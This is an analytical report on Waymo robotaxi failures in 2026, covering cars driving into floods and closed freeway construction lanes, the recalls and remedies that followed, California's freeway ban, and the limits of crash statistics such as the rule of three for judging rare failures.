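The restrictions reduce the number of floods the cars encounter, but a car that does reach one still has the software that drove into the water in San Antonio. They are a sensible temporary measure because Waymo could apply them within hours, while engineers may need months to develop and test new driving behaviour. Critics wanted the same kind of restriction around school buses.

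This approach works only if Waymo knows in advance where the water will be. Official weather alerts help with a slow, widespread storm, but a blocked drain can flood a single underpass within minutes. Some floods, such as those from a burst water main, have nothing to do with the weather. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked Waymo how a car would respond to that kind of flood, but Waymo did not answer.

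Waymo also paused its San Antonio service. By 12 May, its cars were driving there again without riders, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

### The cars that got stuck in Atlanta

On 20 May 2026, a month after the restrictions took effect, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta during the evening rush hour. An empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater in the North Avenue corridor, where fire officials also found another unoccupied vehicle (The Watchers, *Flash floods strand vehicles and suspend Waymo robotaxi operations in Atlanta, Georgia*, 2026). Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo stopped in water almost up to its headlights.

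The interim remedy had not kept the car out of the floodwater. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect. The storm developed faster than the system for avoiding floods could respond, and Waymo had not yet installed a final remedy for how its cars handle floods. The Next Web describes this less precisely as the failure of a "software patch".

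A passenger's experience was worse. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, needed two and a half hours for what would normally be a 20-minute trip, because her Waymo got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at what she described as normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then drove out by itself.
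- Under a bridge near Mechanicsville, it took the right lane and got stuck, while other cars were getting through shallower water in the left lane.

The first of these places was not a higher-speed road, so at least one of the Atlanta failures fell outside Waymo's description of the defect. This suggests that the recall defined the problem too narrowly. The published accounts do not give speed limits for the other two roads or for the street where the empty car stopped, so it is unclear whether they fit the description.

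The second stop may also have been a different kind of failure. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down. Knudsen told WSB-TV that her Waymo did not seem to slow as much as she expected before it hit the water. The software may have failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless, and a passenger couldn't tell which.

She also said a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car out of the water. Waymo had told Senator Markey that its remote staff only advise the cars, so the agent may have suggested a reverse path that the ADS then followed, which would look the same to a passenger.

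Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio remained closed to riders. Semafor counted six cities with flood pauses, but most reports named these five. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* attributes all five suspensions to trouble with flooded streets, but it describes no particular incident in Dallas or Houston, where Waymo may have acted on the forecast alone. Waymo also paused freeway rides that month because of a separate problem with construction zones.

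Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after a week and said rides were back in every city where it had paused them, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and wanted regulators to first require proof that the cars could drive safely in bad weather. Waymo had reopened without announcing a final remedy, so her objection had merit, although lawyers like her may profit from crashes.

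### The cars that stopped at puddles in Austin

Two weeks before the Atlanta storm, a Waymo in Austin made the opposite mistake by stopping at water on North Lamar Boulevard, just south of 5th Street, and blocking a lane. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through. Wilkins, in *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, describes the water as a small puddle under an overpass, though it may have been deeper in front of the Waymo than in the next lane.

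Wilkins also describes a video from the same storm in which at least two other Waymos drove into a flooded stretch of road in the south-east of the city and stopped too late, when they were already in the water. Elsewhere during the storm, Waymo's cars had stopped too early.

### Why a single threshold produces both errors

Suppose the software estimates the water's depth and stops the car whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose also that the errors in its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, and that the car meets only harmless puddles 10 centimetres deep and dangerous floods 40 centimetres deep.

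| Threshold | Puddles at which the car stops | Floods that the car enters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 25 cm | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 40 cm | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |

Lowering the threshold keeps more cars out of floods but stops more of them at puddles. Uber's braking software had a similar trade-off between false alarms and late stops. Puddles are also far more common than floods. If the fleet meets 1,000 puddles for every flood, the 10-centimetre threshold causes 500 needless stops per flood. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software makes this decision, but any fixed threshold applied to uncertain estimates will produce both kinds of error.

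More accurate depth measurement reduces both kinds of error. If the standard deviation falls to 5 centimetres, a threshold of 25 centimetres misclassifies only about one in 700 puddles and the same share of floods.

The model also suggests why a car might enter water and then stop in it. The software keeps making new estimates as it drives, and any one of them can exceed the threshold. With the original errors and a threshold of 25 centimetres, a car that makes ten independent estimates while crossing a harmless puddle has an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one that makes it stop. Real estimates made moments apart would share many errors, so the true figure would be lower. A car already in shallow water still needs a different rule from one at the edge, because stopping in the water may be worse than driving on or reversing out.

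The threshold could also vary with the situation. It might be lower where a current is visible or the map shows a dip, and higher where the car has just detected several others crossing in the same lane. The traffic in the left lane under the Atlanta bridge was useful evidence of this kind. But other drivers are not fully reliable guides, because people drive into floods too. In the same storm, a woman in Atlanta was stranded on top of her car.

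### San Francisco in November, and the missing final remedy

Waymo's cars still had trouble with water six months later, when a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance, but at least five cars stalled in flooded streets, according to a count by Mayor Daniel Lurie reported in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

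At about 10.20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street, and a Waymo stopped in front of the water in one of the few passable lanes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also relays a post by a rider, Edward Frazer, whose car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Frazer could no longer reach Waymo's support staff, and he suspected too many people were calling at once. If he was right, the flood had caused the same kind of backlog as the blackout. Stopping at a flooded street is safer than driving into it, but if enough cars stop during a storm, they can block traffic.

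Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. and reopened the next day. It paused again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the next storm arrived. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and essential city work. Waymo had also paused Bay Area rides after a flash flood warning in December 2025, as Futurism reported, so the precaution predates the recall. Pausing works well when forecasters predict a storm, but it leaves riders without the service.

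NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to file an amended recall report describing the final remedy. As of late November, almost seven months after the recall, no amendment appears to be public, although most vehicle recalls have a final remedy within 60 days. For its later recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo did describe a remedy, which includes new software, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

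Waymo said in May that it was working on further software updates, so it may have improved how its cars handle water without announcing it. It also faces less pressure from the usual recall rules than a carmaker, because it owns every car in this recall and has no customers to notify of the delay.

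## Waymo cars in closed freeway construction zones

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had updated its cars' software to keep them out of closed freeway construction zones, but that autumn they drove into closed freeway lanes again. The company had begun carrying riders on freeways only in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By mid-November 2026, it had told regulators of 24 cases in which a car entered a closed ramp or lane. Because Waymo changed its software or its restrictions after each group of cases, the record is unusually good evidence of whether a fix worked.

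### From ramp signs to cones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. In its amended report for recall 26E035, which NHTSA has published, Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs, and that it restricted freeway driving until it had improved their "awareness and response to freeway closures".

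The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have entered them into its routing system beforehand. The cars could also have recognised the signs at the ramp. The ramp is the last good place to keep a car out, because a car that has joined a freeway cannot turn round, and the next exit may be kilometres away.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. They were already on the freeway, in open lanes, and drove between the cones into the closed lanes beside them. The April measures may still have worked for ramps, but they evidently had not solved the whole problem, because a list of closed ramps doesn't help a car that is already driving past cones on the freeway.

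The 13 cases occurred on only three days, so several cars may have entered the same closure one after another, just as two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in 2023. The cars may therefore have mishandled far fewer than 13 closures. The clusters also suggest that Waymo did not warn the rest of the fleet quickly enough after the first car entered a closure.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS and could drive on freeways without a human driver.

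### A passenger's account

In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée through the Bay Area entered a freeway construction zone. Slade told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Slade had already described the ride in a social media post on 19 May, which Barmann (2026) reproduces in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. He wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and "sped away from the cops". The video with the post is mostly audio. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo offered three free rides to a rider, apparently Slade, who had feared for their life.

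His car was probably one of the seven, given the date of the post, although Waymo did not identify individual rides in the recall report. Waymo's description of the defect, that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and "drive at speed" there, supports the main points of his account. The remedy also includes a better response to emergency vehicles in such zones, which suggests that at least one car had responded badly to them.

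Slade was less able to know why the car behaved as it did. The software may have sped up because it treated the closed lane as a clear one, even though speeding up on an empty stretch of road with police behind it made the car look as if it was fleeing. He also couldn't tell whether the car had failed to recognise the construction zone or had entered it to avoid the trucks.

### Why a closed lane can look like the safest one

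Waymo said the defect arose because the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both. In this report's terms, the first is a detection or interpretation failure and the second is a priority failure. Waymo did not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars made each error.

Higher speeds make a closed lane harder to recognise because the car must detect it from farther away. A car travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². From 150 metres away, a cone 90 centimetres tall and 30 centimetres wide takes up about a third of a degree vertically and a tenth of a degree horizontally. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, only about three will hit the cone. With cones every 40 metres, the software must work out from three or four of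 these faint objects that a lane is closed.

The gaps between cones are also wide enough to drive through. In a 40-metre gap, a car five metres long has 35 metres in which to cross the line of cones, which takes 1.2 seconds at 65 mph. A car two metres wide must move sideways at about 1.7 metres per second to do this, roughly as fast as in a brisk lane change. The Cruise car that drove into wet concrete had also got past cones, but on a freeway a car can do this without slowing down or touching anything.

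Software that compares the risk of a collision in each lane could rate a closed lane as the safest, because it often has less traffic than the open lanes. Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards", but they might include a lorry drifting out of its lane or debris on the road.

The two causes can reinforce each other. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that the next lane is closed, a penalty *K* for entering a closed lane and a penalty *h* for staying near the hazard. The car changes lanes whenever

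*p* × *K* < *h*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *K* is 100 and *h* is 20. If the software assigns a probability of 1 to the lane being closed, the left side is 100 and the car stays out. If it assigns only 0.1, the left side is 10, which is below *h*, and the car goes in. Raising *K* to 1,000 corrects that mistake by raising the left side to 100. But if the software assigns a probability of only 0.01, the left side is still 10 and the car still goes in. Changing the priorities therefore cannot make up for very poor recognition.

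The developer also cannot make *K* enormous, because a car at 65 mph may have to enter an empty closed lane to avoid hitting a stalled lorry. Around school buses, Waymo could rank staying put above clearing the way because a stopped car can nearly always stay stopped. The priority change for closed lanes needs more testing than the one for school buses, since it must stop the car from entering closed lanes for minor reasons while still allowing emergency manoeuvres.

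### The June remedy

When Waymo filed the recall, it had only an interim remedy, which was to restrict freeway driving, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). The first version of the recall report, dated 17 June, described the planned remedy in general terms. The amended version of 2 July lists these changes:

| Change | When it could help |
|---|---|
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones | Before the car reaches the closure |
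| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | As the car approaches |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | As the car chooses a lane |
| Lower speed when the ADS detects that it may be in a zone | After entry, or when in doubt |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the ADS detects that it may be in a zone | After entry, or when in doubt |
| More scope for remote assistance | After entry |

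The lower speed may be the most valuable of these changes because it limits the harm when the others fail. Suppose a worker steps out 30 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 25 mph, the car stops in about 15 metres. At 65 mph, it hits the worker at about 56 mph. The ADS can slow down without confirming that it is in a construction zone, but it must at least recognize the possibility.

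Remote assistance is better suited to getting a car out of a closed construction zone than to keeping it from entering one, because a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It wrote that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, before all of them had been updated, but it could have started with cars that already had the new software.

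Press reports put the return about a month later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported it on 29 July, and Barmann wrote the next day that Bay Area cars would be back on freeways within days. The dates are compatible if Waymo first returned to freeways in other cities, or without passengers. The return date affects how long the remedy had been in use when the next cases came to light. By then, Bay Area riders had probably had freeway service for little more than three months.

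### Closed lanes again in October and November

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, after similar incidents earlier that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a recall report in which Waymo counted eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The Burlingame cars are presumably among the eight.

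On 6 November, Waymo changed its conditions for freeway driving so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, according to *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama. Waymo said that none of the 11 autumn cases involved a collision or an injury.

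The table sets each of Waymo's responses beside the cases that followed it.

| Waymo's response in 2026 | Next cases made public |
|---|---|
| April: freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures | 18 May: seven cars in the Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June: new software and operational changes | 1 October to 6 November: eight cases |
| 6 November: narrower conditions for freeway driving | 9 November: three cars |
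| 11 November: no driverless freeway rides | None by the end of November |

The 6 November change failed most clearly. It was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three cars reached closed lanes within days. Like the flood restrictions that failed in Atlanta, it depended on knowing where the hazard was. That is hard to know in construction zones because crews can close a lane at short notice or move the cones during the night.

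### The police traffic break

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic behind them, usually to keep it away from a crew or an obstruction ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

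Waymo has not explained this incident. The ADS may have detected a slow vehicle with flashing lights but not recognised that nobody was allowed to pass it. On a freeway, it is often correct to move over and pass a police car with its lights on, because the police car has stopped someone at the roadside. Passing one during a traffic break defeats the purpose of the break, because the passing car may arrive at high speed where people are working in the road.

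The I-280 incident shows that the June remedy was narrow, but it is poor evidence of whether the remedy worked as designed. Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles only for when the ADS detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the car on I-280 had no sign that it was in one, the improvement would not have applied.

### Did the June fix fail?

The autumn cases show that the June remedy did not reliably keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Unlike some of the school bus violations in Austin, these cases can't be blamed on cars that hadn't been updated, because Waymo had finished the freeway update three months before the first of them.

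It is harder to say which part of the remedy fell short. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a one-line description of the new fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he attributes to California's DMV but links to Waymo's recall report. The description mentions recognition, as in June, but not the avoidance of other hazards. Perhaps the change of priorities worked but the improved recognition did not. However, the description is more a summary of what happened than an explanation of the cause, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds only that Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances".

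The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation ADS, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. If most of the autumn cases involved the sixth generation, the June software might have worked well on the cars Waymo designed it for. Waymo's reported count does not separate the two generations.

The number of cases is also weak evidence of whether the cars improved. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the fleet had grown by autumn, Austin had joined the freeway service in September, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. A fair comparison would need the number of closures that the cars met in each period, which Waymo has not published.

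At the autumn rate, the fleet would have had about 27 cases between 25 June and 30 September, yet none from that summer are public. The gradual return to freeways may explain some of the gap. Waymo may also have left out earlier cases by starting its count on 1 October. If there were few or no cases that summer, the June fix may have worked at first, and something may have changed in the autumn, such as a new software release, the arrival of sixth-generation cars on freeways or a different pattern of road works. A new release had brought out the school bus fault in 2025.

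Waymo's logs could help show how well the June remedy worked. If the cars slowed down inside the closed lanes, that part of the remedy worked, even though the cars should not have been there. If they kept driving at full speed, the ADS probably did not detect signs of a construction zone. Until Waymo publishes such details, the evidence supports calling the remedy insufficient, though it may have partly worked.

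### California's ban and Waymo's second pause

On 11 November, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and carrying passengers. The order became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

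The DMV cited the two incidents of 5 and 6 November and the similar ones of 18 May. According to CBS News, it said the November incidents came "despite a prior restriction" and after Waymo had taken corrective action. That restriction may have been an earlier DMV order or limits that Waymo had placed on itself. The DMV based the ban partly on the failure of earlier measures, so another promise of better software was unlikely to satisfy it.

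Waymo replied that its "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101 had not involved any injuries or collisions. In that statement, which Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* quotes in full, the company does not mention the police traffic break on I-280. Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 11 cases in 40 days, at least three of them on one day.

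The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the danger was small. Even if each entry into a closed lane carried a one in ten chance of a collision, which would be far too dangerous for the workers, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance of 11 entries without one.

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day as the ban, although California's order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas. It was the company's second general freeway pause of the year and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the second since the service began. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, tests would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget describes these as tests outside California, but the ban as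 Groveman worded it applies to driverless vehicles and may allow tests in California with a person at the wheel.

Because of the pause, trips that would have used a freeway now take longer on city streets or are no longer practical. Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week.

Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November, the same day as the one over emergency workers' directions at junctions. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy while it worked on a fix for closed freeway lanes. Waymo does not appear to have announced a return to freeways by early December. In California, it must give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the agency decides whether they may return.

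## What crash statistics can and cannot say about rare failures

A self-driving fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still fail in ways that few people would. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. None of the 11 Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hit anything, so these failures won't count against the company in a comparison of crash rates.

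People often crash because they speed, drink or look at a phone. An ADS does not have these lapses, but it may handle a flooded road or a line of cones worse than a person would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, 3.9 in ordinary situations and 0.1 in very unusual ones. If an ADS has 1 crash in ordinary situations and 0.3 in unusual ones over the same distance, its total of 1.3 is about two thirds lower, even though it has three times as many crashes in unusual situations.

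### How Waymo compares with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers covering 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares the company's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The 271.3-million-mile figures on Waymo's website use the same method but are more recent than the paper.

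The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each crash to the police. They needed this step because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most drivers never would. Their study is a preprint and still depends on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

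A third approach uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one comparison that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Waymo's result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims (Swiss Re and Waymo) | 25.3 million | 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims, 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims |
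| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | About 50 million | 68 per cent fewer crashes, 81 per cent fewer injury crashes |
| Crashes by type (Waymo, peer-reviewed) | 56.7 million | 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, 95 per cent fewer with serious injury or death |

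The intersection and pedestrian figures come from Waymo's own summary of the peer-reviewed paper.

The uncertainty depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo had. IIHS counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that people would probably have reported. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Assuming the human rate is exact, a standard 95 per cent interval around 64 crashes puts the reduction between 60 and 76 per cent. Waymo plots its own intervals on charts, but its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. The same calculation puts the reduction in injury crashes between 79 and 85 per cent.

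The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, against an expected 58, so its interval is wider, at roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it has not yet obtained the police report. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent, still a large improvement.

The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would be expected to have 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, and just two single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72. Collisions with chains, gates and poles would count as single-vehicle crashes, but Waymo's cars mostly hit these objects slowly and without hurting anyone, so most such collisions don't appear in the injury count. The low count is therefore strong evidence that the cars rarely run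 off the road, but weak evidence that they recognise chains well.

Results also differ by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker San Francisco result. The choice of baseline probably matters too, because Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's method raises the human rate in San Francisco. That adjustment is reasonable, but it means the two percentages are not directly comparable. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', from a small sample.

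### The main objections

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants who could be injured. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says Waymo's car was empty in 45 per cent of its reported crashes, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries, but replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes are down by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

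*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect across all US operators. Among the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28 per cent involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. The share was 44 per cent when the robotaxi was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Scaling up Waymo's 183 injury crashes by the same ratio, 44 to 28, gives about 285, which is still 72 per cent below the human figure. This is only a rough guide, because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed, but the objection seems to reduce Waymo's advantage without removing it.

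Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also pointed out that rear-end crashes make up about 80 per cent of Waymo's crashes, compared with about 30 per cent nationally. That share can rise even when rear-end crashes become less frequent, if other types of crash fall by more. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 per cent less often.

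Another dispute concerns the human baseline, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog considers that standard much too low. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of its service on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers. If we assume, for illustration, that excluding impaired and distracted drivers would halve the human injury-crash rate from 3.77 to 1.89 per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64 per cent lower. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns particular failures. Shaun Kildare, the campaign group's research director, told Hawkins that people have driven onto train tracks too, but that a driver with billions of dollars of training "should be better than the worst of our drivers".

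Kildare also called Waymo's mileage a "drop in the bucket" beside the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the number of crashes in its own sample and the size of the difference matter, not its fraction of national driving. This answers the criticism for injury crashes, as the narrow interval around 183 crashes shows, but not for deaths, which Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare.

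### The rule of three

When an event has not happened at all, its absence still puts a limit on how common it can be. Let *r* be the true rate per mile and *n* the number of miles driven. If events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−*r* × *n*).

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

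This is the rule of three. Suppose that a fleet has driven 200 million miles, a total that Waymo passed in February 2026, without a death. The upper bound is

3 / 200,000,000 = 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Even 200 million miles without a death would not establish that a fleet was safer than average. At the national rate, a fleet would average 2.2 deaths over that distance and have about an 11 per cent chance of none. It would need about 273 million miles without a death for the 95 per cent upper bound on its death rate to match the national rate, and about 545 million for the bound to be half the national rate. A single death in 200 million miles would raise the bound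 to about 2.4 per 100 million miles.

The perfect record in this example is hypothetical. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. The upper bound for that period alone is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways and rural roads.

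### New cities, freeways and software releases

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A robotaxi fleet breaks this assumption whenever it enters a new city, starts using a new kind of road or installs new software, so its earlier miles may be weak evidence of the risk on new ones.

Waymo's own figures provide much less evidence when they are split by city. The company reports no crashes with serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or the Atlanta area.

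| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta area | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of a lower rate than that of human drivers, and the Austin record is borderline. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so a count of zero is weak evidence of a lower rate.

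These comparisons exclude freeways because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them to compare statistically. The data from the 271.3 million miles therefore don't directly measure how safely its cars drive at 65 mph.

Combining crash data from many software releases, as Waymo does, can also hide a recent fault. Waymo rightly argues that splitting the data would make the results less certain, and that researchers also combined releases when they studied older technology such as automatic emergency braking. But if a new release doubled the injury-crash rate for four weeks in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, it would cause about 11 extra crashes. Adding these to the existing 183 would change Waymo's overall reduction only from 82 to 81 per cent. Waymo says it tests each release before it goes on the road, but its tests did not stop the release that brought out the school bus fault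 in 2025.

For a rare failure after a new release, the fleet's mileage cancels out of the rule. If a fleet has gone *w* weeks without the failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 3/*w* cases a week. After five clear weeks, that is still about one case every 12 days. A larger fleet gives a tighter bound per mile, but it also drives more miles each week, so the weekly bound stays the same. This is one reason to be careful about Waymo's freeway update of June 2026, after which no new cases became public until October.

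### Failures that leave no crash report

NHTSA's order covers crashes. Most of the failures that have led to complaints about Waymo since 2025 were not crashes, so they became known in other ways.

| Failure | How it came to light | When it would enter the crash statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped in traffic during a blackout | State filings, videos and city records | If another vehicle hit one |
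| Cars blocking ambulances or fire crews | Emergency services and witnesses | If there was a collision on the way |
| Illegal passes of stopped school buses | Cameras on the buses | If the car hit something or someone |
| Entry into closed freeway lanes | Recall reports, passengers and police | If the car hit a barrier, vehicle or worker |

Waymo says its analysis accounts for cars that stop unexpectedly, since it includes any crash in which another driver hits one. But its crash rate doesn't include harm caused by delays, even if a patient dies because a stopped car blocked an ambulance. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the Austin shooting in March 2026, though the emergency service told Axios that there was no significant effect on patient care (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026)).

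A CNN investigation in June 2026 drew on government records, police reports and lawsuits. According to SFist (2026), it found new problems that city agencies, regulators and emergency crews are still struggling to deal with, including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Close calls can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but we cannot calculate a rate from records like these because nobody collects the close calls that drew no complaint. There is also no equivalent count for human drivers.

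Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, is also cautious about its result. He told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than human drivers where they operate, and that crash rates are one very important measure of safety among many.

### More incidents, or more miles?

*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a report carried by The Star in August 2026, described cars in 15 US cities that kept meeting situations "they have no script to handle". We would expect a growing fleet to have more glitches even if each car drives as well as before. If incidents triple while mileage quadruples, the rate per mile falls by a quarter. The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

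The rate of failures per mile is the better guide to whether the driving has improved. The public also has reason to care about the raw count, because it better reflects how much trouble the cars cause. A fire department has to deal with every blocked street, however many miles the fleet drove that week.

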